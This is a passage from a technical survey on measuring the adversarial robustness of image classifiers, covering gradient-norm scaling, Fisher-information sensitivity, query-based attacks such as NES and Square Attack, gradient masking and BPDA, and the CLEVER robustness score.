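- Half of the units' inputs are negative, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit.
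- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated.
- For the ℓ1 result, every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output.

The derivative of a score with respect to a pixel is a sum over the active paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. On average, the squared derivative is the sum of the squared products, because the cross terms cancel. Each unit with n inputs on a path contributes a factor of 2/n for the weight and 1/2 for the chance that the unit is active, for a total factor of 1/n. A random walk backwards from the score that reaches this unit also has probability 1/n of choosing a particular input. The walk must end at some pixel, so the contributions of all the pixels add up to 1. The gradient's squared length therefore averages 1 in any architecture that meets the assumptions, and each of the d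 derivatives is about 1/√d in size.

Increasing the image size from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies d by 49, so the ℓ1 norm, which grows as √d, should increase sevenfold. The effect of a Euclidean attack grows by the same factor if the budget allows the same change per pixel, because the total length of the perturbation then also grows as √d.

The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, or networks with layers that average neighbouring values. A separate theorem predicts that averaging reduces the gradients. Trained networks with averaging layers were more robust than others, but their gradients were about ten times larger than predicted.

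A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, since the margin could be large too or the gradient could change along the way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) addresses both possibilities for random convolutional networks with two classes. It shows that, with high probability, the output is at most a in magnitude, the gradient norm is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance against the initial gradient lowers a positive output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

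The required distance stays roughly constant as images grow, while the length of the image grows as √d, so the perturbation shrinks as 1/√d relative to the image. A single gradient step is enough to find the perturbation. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes ReLU, and it doesn't apply to trained networks.

The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained similar networks on each size. Copying adds no information, and a network that averaged the copies would have the same ℓ1 gradient norm at every size. But the norm on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability to PGD grew with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Increasingly strong adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it,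 at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

Vulnerability also grew with image size when large photographs from 12 classes were shrunk to different sizes, so copying pixels does not fully explain the growth.

An evaluator who measures gradients only on training images can wrongly conclude that a network is becoming less vulnerable. After about 50 passes through the data, gradients on the training images were shrinking and no longer depended on image size, while gradients on test images were still growing and remained proportional to √d. Over the same period, the networks became more vulnerable to attack, even though their error rate on clean test images kept falling.

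### Fisher information

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure changes in the model's probabilities instead of its scores. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum, so it has no linear term there. For small perturbations,

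KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σₖ pₖ(∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ.

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, and F is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. The largest eigenvalue of F measures the worst case per unit of squared perturbation length, and the corresponding eigenvector gives its direction. Unlike the Jacobian's largest singular value, F gives no weight to perturbations that raise all the scores equally, because these leave the probabilities unchanged.

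Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, show that with two classes, the Fisher information matrix's only nonzero eigenvalue is exactly p₁p₂ times the squared norm of the margin's gradient. Its eigenvector points along that gradient. In the two-pixel example, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, so the eigenvalue is 0.105 × 25 ≈ 2.6. For a perturbation of length 0.1 towards the boundary, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.013, close to the true value of 0.015. At the boundary, it gives 0.21, while the true value is 0.33.

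For a CIFAR-10 image, F has more than nine million entries, but an evaluator never has to build it. The power method works for F as it does for the Jacobian. It starts with the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability, and each multiplication by F uses only the ten class gradients. Alternatively, an evaluator can compute a 10 × 10 matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F. Its entry for classes i and j is √(pᵢpⱼ) times the dot product of their log-probability gradients.

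In timing tests by Zhang and colleagues with 100,000 inputs and ten classes, finding the small matrix's eigenvalues directly took 0.0016 seconds and power iteration took 0.014. With 10,000 classes, the direct method took 30 seconds and power iteration took 1.4. Because the gradients were randomly generated, these times exclude the backward pass that a real model needs for every class.

Their third method draws random vectors z, computes zᵀFz/zᵀz and takes the largest result, which can never exceed the largest eigenvalue of F. With 10,000 inputs, ten classes and 1,000 draws, using vectors in the input space gave an estimate 99.83% too low. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions produces on average only about one ten-thousandth of the worst-case effect, and taking the best of 1,000 draws helps little. Applying the method to the small matrix, where the vectors had only ten coordinates, reduced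 the shortfall to 13.91%. With 1,000 classes, it rose to 73.85%.

Random vectors in the class space are therefore useful only to someone who has already computed the gradients. To test a model without access to its weights, Zhang and colleagues perturb the input in random directions and record the changes in log-probability. For one network, this gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95 on chest X-rays, and 0.0032 instead of 0.73 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The value for chest X-rays was still higher, but the ratio between the two datasets fell from about 8 to less than 2.

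An evaluator without the weights would do better to average zᵀFz over random vectors z of length 1 than to take the maximum. The average is the sum of F's eigenvalues divided by d, so multiplying it by d gives the sum. That sum equals the largest eigenvalue when there are two classes and is at most nine times the largest eigenvalue when there are ten.

### Confident predictions

A small eigenvalue at a confident prediction does not guarantee robustness, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a stable, robust region. In their approximation, the eigenvalue at a confident prediction is about e^(−g)·‖∇g‖², where g is the margin and ∇g its gradient. Multiplying the scores by ten makes the squared gradient norm 100 times larger, but it also shrinks the exponential factor, from e^(−2) to e^(−20) for a margin of 2.0. In the two-pixel example, the eigenvalue falls from 2.6 to 0.000005,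 while the adversarial distance stays at 0.40. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks for the same reason, which can also cause gradient masking.

An experiment on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models fits this pattern. VGG16 had an average eigenvalue of 0.09, compared with 2.18 for DenseNet121, yet PGD made it misclassify 56% of the images it had classified correctly. But VGG16 also had smaller gradients than DenseNet121, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of confidence.

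The problem is worse for another summary that Zhang and colleagues use, the average of 1 divided by the eigenvalue. This average was about 98,000 for VGG16 and between 5 and 125 for the other three models. In a sample of 500 images, one image with an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ would raise it by 200,000, so a few very confident predictions can determine a model's score.

Sengupta and Anastasio describe the Fisher measure as strictly local and note that the effect of a larger perturbation also depends on its sign and on the margin. With two classes, an evaluator can correct for confidence by including the margin:

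r ≈ g·√(p₁p₂ / largest eigenvalue).

For the original scores, this gives a distance of 2.0 × √(0.105/2.6) ≈ 0.40, and the distance is the same for the scores multiplied by ten. The formula is the margin divided by its gradient norm, written in terms of the eigenvalue. With more classes, the largest eigenvalue combines the gradients of several margins, so the evaluator has to calculate the distance to each rival class separately.

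## Searching for worst-case directions with random perturbations

With thousands of input dimensions, a random perturbation almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose, and testing many more helps very little. An evaluator can still find that direction with random perturbations by combining the score changes they cause, or by using each result to choose the next perturbation.

### The best of many random directions

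The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation whose direction has cosine t with the worst-case direction must be 1/t times as long as the smallest successful attack. For a random direction, t is typically about 1/√d in size, as the linear case showed, and much larger values are extremely rare. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on Fisher information, cite a theorem by which the chance of reaching a given t falls exponentially with d·t². For small t, the chance is roughly exp(−d·t²/2). The best of N draws is about as lucky as a one-in-N event, and setting the chance equal to 1/N gives

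best cosine ≈ √(2 ln N / d).

For 700,000 draws, this is about 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on ImageNet, or angles of 85 and 89 degrees. The luckiest draw would therefore have to be about 11 times as long as the smallest attack on CIFAR-10, and about 75 times as long on ImageNet, to reach a flat boundary. (The formula is slightly optimistic. At this N, the average best cosine is about 7% lower.)

The best cosine grows very slowly with the number of draws, N, because N appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises the best cosine by 41%. Doubling the cosine reached with 700,000 draws would take more than 10²³ draws.

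The formula also accounts for the 99.83% shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found with the best of 1,000 random vectors in 10,000 dimensions. Their sensitivity measure depends on the squared cosine, which is 0.14% by the formula, so the predicted shortfall is 99.86%.

### Noise that leans towards an attack

Rossolini compared gradient attacks with 700,000 random draws per image, which were enough to detect errors with a probability of around one in a million. The random draws still usually fooled far fewer images than the gradient attacks did. To study perturbations between random noise and an attack, Rossolini then biased the noise towards the attack. The method takes the direction of a successful attack as a vector of length 1, multiplies it by a factor κ, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. It then scales the sum to the size of the attack. The resulting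 perturbation is purely random at κ = 0 and approaches the attack as κ grows.

The Gaussian part has a length of about √d, so the cosine between the biased noise and the attack is about

κ / √(d + κ²).

Rossolini proposes κ = d^(1/4) as a reference value, at which the noise still outweighs the bias. This makes κ about 20 for ImageNet (an angle of 87 degrees) and about 7 for CIFAR-10 (82 degrees).

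The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 4/255 and 256 noisy draws per photograph. Rossolini designed the DN attack to find directions that still work when noise surrounds them. It averages the gradients at several noisy copies before each step.

| Attack | Success rate of the attack | Errors under biased noise at the reference value | κ needed for 25% errors | Angle at that κ |
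|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 | 84° |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 | 82° |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 | 68° |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 | 58° |

Twenty-step PGD succeeds on every photograph, but noise biased towards its perturbations at the reference value causes an error in only 1.5% of draws. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-32 and the same budget, the figures are 99.9% and 1.8%. Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits very narrow sets of directions, which reveal little about the risk from random noise.

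The low error rates don't show that the regions of error are narrow. Even if everything beyond a flat boundary were an error, biased noise would rarely cross it, because only a small part of the noise points toward the boundary. With a Euclidean budget of 1.0, noise at the reference value moves the photograph only 0.05 in the attack's direction. It causes errors in 5.3% of draws, as expected if the boundary lay within 0.05 of about one photograph in twenty. The gap between how far the noise and the attack move the photograph in that direction is larger under the limit on the change per pixel. Scaling Gaussian noise until its largest coordinate equals 4/255 leaves most coordinates several times smaller, whereas PGD can use the full 4/255 almost everywhere. At the reference value, the scaled noise moves the photograph only 1% or 2% as far in the attack's direction as the attack does.

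This may also be why FGSM does better than PGD under biased noise, although FGSM is the weaker attack. When noise moves an image only a short way in the attack's direction, its effect depends on the slope near the original image, which FGSM measures. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can end up with a perturbation that works only at full length.

The reference value also does not describe noise that a model would meet by chance. On ImageNet, its cosine of 0.05 is four times the highest cosine that 700,000 uniform draws would produce. An evaluator would need more than 10⁸⁵ uniform draws on ImageNet, and roughly 20 trillion on CIFAR-10, to find one direction that matched the attack as well as the reference value does.

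Rossolini also asked whether the images most at risk under biased noise are also the most at risk under uniform noise. With biases towards the DN attack, the two rankings of images agree closely at κ = 2 and clearly less at κ = 10, and the rank correlation falls sharply as κ increases further. The correlation is still fairly high around the reference value. Part of the decline may come from the measurement, because 256 uniform draws will produce no errors for most of the robust images. Those images tie for last place in the uniform-noise ranking, while stronger bias separates them in the biased-noise ranking. Larger noise or more draws might preserve more of the agreement.

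### Combining draws into a gradient estimate

An evaluator who can see the model's scores can do more with random draws than count errors. Multiplying each perturbation by the change it caused in the margin, and averaging the results, gives an estimate of the margin's gradient:

estimated gradient = (1/Nσ) · Σ [g(x + σξᵢ) − g(x)] · ξᵢ.

Here g is the margin and each ξᵢ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The average adds perturbations that raise the margin and subtracts those that lower it, so their components along the gradient accumulate while the other components tend to cancel. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) explains that, for a curved model, the estimate equals on average the mean gradient over the noisy region.

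In a linear model, the estimate's component along the true gradient has the correct length on average, and the noise perpendicular to it is about √(d/N) times as long. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about √(N/(N + d)). The table compares this estimate with the single best draw.

| Draws | Best draw, CIFAR-10 | Average, CIFAR-10 | Best draw, ImageNet | Average, ImageNet |
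|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.077 | 0.87 | 0.011 | 0.25 |
| 700,000 | 0.094 | 0.998 | 0.013 | 0.91 |

Averaging 27 draws gives a direction as good as the best of 700,000 draws. The perturbations can also be tiny. Roith and colleagues use a noise scale of 0.001.

An attack called natural evolution strategies (NES) repeats this estimate many times, moving the image a short way along the estimated gradient after each one. The version that Roith and colleagues tested uses 50 noisy copies per estimate, in 25 opposite pairs. On CIFAR-10, one such estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with the true gradient. But the errors of successive steps partly cancel, and the attack made a ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong answer on every image. It took an average of 1,822 queries, or about 36 steps, and changed each coordinate by at most 0.05 (12.75/255).

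In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared the paths of NES and PGD on the same images. In their view, NES needs many more queries because it has to estimate a direction that PGD can compute. They also found that some images required many queries for every query-based attack, and that these images lay far from the decision boundary in two-dimensional plots. The number of queries an attack needs is therefore a rough measure of adversarial distance.

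### Keeping the changes that work

An attacker can lower the margin without estimating the gradient by trying random changes and keeping those that help. For the cat image from the earlier sections, the margin is 2.0, all 3,072 derivatives have magnitude 0.03, and the budget is 8/255. If the attacker first moves each coordinate up or down by 8/255 at random, the effects nearly cancel and the margin stays close to 2.0. Reversing the change to one coordinate then shifts the margin by 0.0019, and half of these reversals lower it. If the attacker tries the coordinates one at a time and keeps only the reversals that help, about 2,100 queries bring the margin to zero. If the attacker instead drew all 3,072 signs afresh for every query, fewer than one draw in 10³⁵⁰ would succeed.

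Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, turned this idea into a strong attack. For a budget that limits the change per pixel, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which changes every colour value by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set the change to each colour within it to +ε or −ε at random.
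3. Run the model. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the answer changes or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish this kind of search from random sampling within the budget. Both use random proposals, but the search builds each one on the earlier proposals that succeeded.

The squares make the attack faster, but it can succeed without them. In one variant, Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels across the image, chose their signs independently, and replaced the stripes with random noise. This variant still fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on every photograph they tested (see table). All four methods in the table could change each coordinate by up to 0.05 and use up to 10,000 queries, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Roith and colleagues applied an existing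 general-purpose method, consensus-based optimisation (CBO), to attacks. CBO keeps a population of noisy copies and pulls them towards an average that gives more weight to the most successful ones.

| Method | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.2% | 1,044 | 715 |
| CBO | 0.1% | 250 | 70 |
| Random search with scattered pixels | 0.0% | 393 | 132 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

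The comparison is approximate because Roith and colleagues ran NES and CBO on 10,000 photographs and restricted both to coarse, low-resolution perturbations, while the other two rows come from 1,000 photographs. CBO lost its advantage on harder tasks. When the attack had to make an Inception network give a chosen wrong answer, CBO took 14,478 queries on average and NES took 10,164.

These low counts also depend on a generous budget and an undefended model. Against an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries per run. It reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% achieved by the best attack with full access to the model. Random search with a million queries per image can therefore do nearly as well as gradients if each proposal builds on the last.

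The Square Attack remains a standard reference. Zheng and colleagues compared 29 query-based attacks, and it was the best of those that use random search. MCG, which also uses gradients from a substitute model, was the best of all the attacks that see the model's scores. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), the Square Attack succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although a newer method found smaller perturbations.

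All these searches need the model's scores, because an attacker who sees only the predicted class can't tell whether a perturbation has helped until that class changes. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that attacks without scores take thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use them.

### Structured perturbations

Independent pixel noise spreads its length evenly over all d dimensions, including many that the model hardly responds to. Structured noise, such as smooth patterns or solid patches, covers a smaller number, m. If these m dimensions contain a share s of the squared length of the margin's gradient, a random direction within them has a typical cosine of √(s/m) with the gradient, compared with 1/√d for pixel noise. Structured noise is therefore better aligned with the gradient only if s is larger than m/d.

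A randomly chosen set of m dimensions has s = m/d on average, so structured noise gains nothing from a smaller search space unless it falls where the model is unusually sensitive. A single-pixel attack, for example, searches over only five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Roith and colleagues ran this search with CBO, using up to 10,000 queries per image for two networks and 40,000 for a third, and changed the network's answer on only 7.5% to 15% of ImageNet photographs.

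Random noise changes a classifier's answer more often when it is restricted to smooth patterns. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, to draw random noise from only the longest waves. They added this noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how often a ResNet-50 changed its answer. At equal Euclidean length, noise restricted to 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions (one in 64) caused the most errors, and noise from the full pixel space caused the fewest.

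Guo and colleagues also ran a gradient attack within the same subspaces to measure how much the restriction hinders an attacker. With 2,352 dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared change per pixel was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, so the perturbations were about 1.6 times as long. The √(d/m) relation predicts perturbations 8 times as long in a random subspace of that size. If the boundary is flat and both attacks came equally close to the shortest perturbations, the 2,352 smooth patterns contain about 40% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 1.6% for a random subspace. The attack became less reliable in smaller subspaces, succeeding on 95.5% of images with 588 dimensions and 56% with 147.

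In the same example, a random smooth pattern would match the gradient about five times as well as random pixel noise, so it could be a fifth as long for the same error rate. At an error rate of 1% on an ImageNet photograph, pixel noise is about 167 times as long as the adversarial distance, and smooth noise would be about 33 times as long. This would help an evaluator because the boundary would have to stay flat over a much shorter range for the half-space formula to hold. The formula would give the distance to the boundary within the smooth subspace, which is about 1.6 times the true r.

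Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, confirmed that the gain comes from the smooth patterns rather than the smaller search space. They controlled which frequencies an attack could use against leading defences from a 2017 competition, and the attack improved only when they kept the low frequencies. Adversarially trained ImageNet models were also about as vulnerable to smooth perturbations as undefended models, although these perturbations were visible at the competition's budget of 16/255. An evaluator who tested such models only with pixel noise or ordinary attacks could overrate the defence.

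Adaptive attacks benefit from smooth noise too. Guo and colleagues halved the number of queries NES needed by restricting it to low frequencies. They also cut the number needed by the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class, to about a quarter, with a median of roughly 1,000. *Guessing Smart* (2018) similarly modifies the boundary attack, using Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. *GSBAᴷ* (2025) describes an attack that draws its noise from the lowest 6.25% of frequencies.

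Solid patches work because a convolutional network begins by applying small filters to blocks of neighbouring pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square covers the most complete blocks. In their tests on ResNet-50, replacing scattered pixels with squares reduced the average number of queries from 401 to 153, and giving each square a uniform colour change reduced it to 73. Against VGG-16, the median was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the photographs.

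Small rotations don't require random search because they have only one parameter, the angle. An evaluator can try every whole degree from −30 to 30 with 61 queries. But rotating a photograph even slightly can change the pixels along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. Errors under rotation reveal a weakness that testing with pixel noise would miss, but they don't show how close the nearest adversarial example is in the norms used for attack budgets.

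## When a sensitivity measurement gives the wrong answer

A sensitivity measurement is most dangerously wrong when it makes a vulnerable model look robust. This can happen when the gradient is too small or points in a useless direction, or when the model's response changes sharply between the input and the edge of the attack budget. Less commonly, a model that resists attacks looks fragile, as happens with a well-known MNIST classifier.

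### Gradient masking

High confidence can mask a model's gradients, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks along with the probability of the wrong classes. If both scores in the earlier two-pixel example are 60 times larger, the margin is 120 and the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁵². Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so the gradient becomes exactly zero, even though the attacker still needs a perturbation of only 0.40.

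*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this problem in two networks trained on voting data. The networks often gave one class a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, which left attacks with no gradient to follow. Replacing the loss with one based on differences between the scores, which don't saturate, fixed this. A sensitivity measurement can avoid the same problem by differentiating the margin instead of the loss.

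Rounding inside a model has a similar effect. A function that rounds its input is flat between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavily quantised networks, which compute with low-precision numbers, can seem to resist gradient attacks for this reason. An attacker can instead compute a perturbation on a full-precision copy and use it against the quantised network.

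Some defences mask gradients by processing the image before the classifier receives it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one row to the next, so it has no useful derivative. The defence's designers had built an attack for it, which left a CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. A new attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%. When the designers added adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which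 is less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

The new attack used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real model forwards, including the encoding, but replaces the encoding with a similar smooth function when it computes derivatives. If the preprocessing step returns nearly the same image, as JPEG compression does, the substitute can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradient is approximate, but accurate enough to find adversarial examples over many steps. In a group of defences that transformed ImageNet photographs, BPDA reduced the accuracy of the strongest from over 60% to 0%.

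If a defence drops units or resizes the image at random, the gradient from one run describes only that run, so an evaluator measuring the model's sensitivity should average the gradient over several runs. Athalye and colleagues averaged in this way before each attack step, and ten runs were enough to break a defence that randomly switches off units.

A model can also learn to mask its gradients without any rounding or preprocessing. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work showing that certain training settings cause masking in models trained with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, and make them look more robust than they are. The review finds no single procedure that handles masking in every kind of system.

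One way to test for masking is to replace the gradient with random noise and run the attack again. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image. The attack performed about as well with noise as with the gradient, which suggests that the gradient carried little useful information.

Another warning sign is when an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients beats one with full access to the model. This happened in the original tests of thermometer encoding, where adversarial examples made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' attack on the defended model left it at 80%.

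Athalye and colleagues also suggest drawing 100,000 or more random perturbations within the budget. If any of them succeeds where the gradient attack failed, that attack is defective. But random perturbations of that size rarely fool even a vulnerable model, so finding no errors is not evidence that the gradients are sound.

### How CLEVER estimates a safe distance

CLEVER, the score that *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced, was designed to measure robustness without relying on any particular attack. It divides the margin over a rival class by L, the largest gradient norm anywhere in the region around the image. The difficulty is finding L. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

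1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image, and compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point, a, as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin at the image by a. Report the result, or R if that is smaller.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. If the distribution of the maxima settles into a stable shape as the batches grow, that shape must belong to one of three families. Only one of them, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper limit:

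G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a.

G(y) is the probability that a batch's maximum is at most y, and b and c control the spread and shape. Suppose a network's margin at some image is 2.0, the 500 maxima lie between 4.6 and 4.9, and the fitted end point is 5.0. The score is 2.0/5.0 = 0.40. For an attack that counts as successful with any wrong answer, CLEVER repeats the procedure for every rival class and reports the smallest score.

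With the settings above, this proxy takes 512,000 gradients per image and rival class, whereas a PGD attack might take a few hundred. But it can be computed where exact methods are too slow, and *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) found it close to the true minimum distance on networks small enough for exact verification. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, includes it among its standard metrics.

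Goodness-of-fit tests supported the reverse Weibull distribution for nearly all images. But the fit can extrapolate only from the sampled slopes, and in high dimensions the samples miss the region near the image, which is the most relevant. The experiments sampled from a ball of radius R = 5. In 3,072 dimensions, 99.8% of that ball's volume lies more than 4.99 from the centre, so practically every sample lands there. For the paper's ordinary convolutional CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.195. CLEVER therefore measures slopes about 25 times as far from the image as the average successful attack, and can miss steeper slopes close by.

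Choosing samples more carefully is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that even approximating the Lipschitz constant L is computationally hard for ReLU networks in general.

### The staircase objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple counterexample. Take any vulnerable network and round each input before it enters:

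h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, this is a staircase with 255 steps between 0 and 1, so it only reduces the image to ordinary 8-bit precision. The network is as vulnerable as before, but its gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore estimates a slope of zero and reports the highest possible score, R.

The theory behind CLEVER requires a limit on how fast the model's output can change, and a staircase function with vertical jumps has no such limit. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples almost never land on one.

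For images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow to go undetected. If they take up a fifth of each step, about 600 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates lie on a ramp in any sample, each with five times the normal slope. The Euclidean gradient norm is then about 2.2 times too large, so CLEVER's score is too low, which is the safer error. For all 512,000 samples to miss the ramps, the ramps would have to take up less than about a billionth of each step, too narrow for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. So although the ramps answer the theoretical objection, the practical danger comes from plain rounding.

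Goodfellow also pointed out that sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, can saturate until their gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell a robust model from a failed measurement.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that the user knows how the model processes its input and can apply BPDA. They round the sampled image, compute the network's gradient at the rounded image, and treat the derivative of the rounding step as 1. They also note that CLEVER uses the raw scores, so saturation in the final probabilities doesn't affect it.

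They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network called DenseNet. The table shows the average scores for Euclidean perturbations.

| Preprocessing | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

Neither kind of preprocessing raised the scores, which is the right result for defences that were already known to fail.

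The reply settles the case of a visible preprocessing step that barely changes the image. Weng and colleagues are also right that backpropagation is largely immune to ordinary rounding errors, since it computes each operation's derivative from a formula. But BPDA helps only if the evaluator knows which step masks the gradient and has a good substitute for it. It offers no obvious remedy for masking that a network has learned, or for saturated units in its hidden layers. Weng and colleagues limit their claim to cases where backpropagation works, and they offer no way to detect when it fails.

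Goodfellow also objected more broadly that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. The original CLEVER results support this objection even without gradient masking. When the target was the least likely class, the score for the ImageNet network Inception-v3 exceeded the distance of a successful attack on 25% of images. The excess was usually small, and for two other ImageNet networks this happened on at most 4% of images. But on CIFAR-10, a network with one hidden layer had an average score of 0.599 against the runner-up class, while attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.262. A CLEVER score is therefore an estimate to compare with attack results, and it doesn't guarantee that the model is safe within that distance.

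### What noise can reveal

Measuring sensitivity with noise of finite size can work even when rounding makes the gradient zero. Suppose the linear model that classifies the cat image first rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. Its gradient is zero, but noise with σ = 0.01 moves a typical value by about two and a half steps. The margin then varies almost exactly as much as it would without rounding, so an evaluator can infer a gradient norm close to the unrounded model's 1.66. Dividing the margin of 2.0 by this norm gives a distance close to the correct 1.20. Counting errors also works, because it needs no derivatives.

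A related check compares the gradient with the measured change in the loss over a small finite distance. *DRIFT* (2025) did this for an ImageNet defence at three distances from 0.0001 to 0.01, along ten random directions per image. The median gradient norm was 1.67, and the predicted and measured slopes typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01. *DRIFT* treats this as evidence against masking.

But a random direction is a poor choice for this comparison. On a 224 by 224 photograph, a gradient norm of 1.67 gives a typical slope of 0.004 along a random direction. A difference of 0.001 to 0.01 is reassuring if it is relative to the slope, but not if it is absolute. Measuring along the gradient would be more informative because the predicted slope there is 1.67.

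Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and measured accuracy under several defences that had already failed against better attacks. These included bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, image denoising and random resizing. None of the defences improved accuracy on the noisy photographs. Ford and colleagues argue that the defences' designers could have used this test to discover the problem.

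In the half-space model, a defence that moves the flat boundary away from the image must also lower the error rate in noise. If a defence seems to resist attacks but doesn't reduce errors in noise, it has probably made the attacks fail without moving the boundary. Measuring the error rate in noise requires no gradients and no knowledge of how the defence works.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Training on noise improves accuracy in noise more than resistance to attack, so a noise-trained model would pass easily. But failing doesn't prove masking, because the half-space model doesn't hold for every classifier.

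### A robust model that does badly in noise

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. The classifier withstands these changes, but Ford and colleagues found that it makes many more errors on noisy images than an ordinary classifier does.

| Accuracy on MNIST | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
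| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise (isolated corrupted pixels) | 81.4% | 27.5% |

Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, with a value of 0. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that the first layer of a network of the same design had learned filters whose output stays at zero until a pixel's value exceeds the attack budget. If an attacker can raise black pixels only to 0.3, doing so therefore doesn't change the output of these filters, no matter how many pixels are raised. In a linear model, the small effects of these changes would add up.

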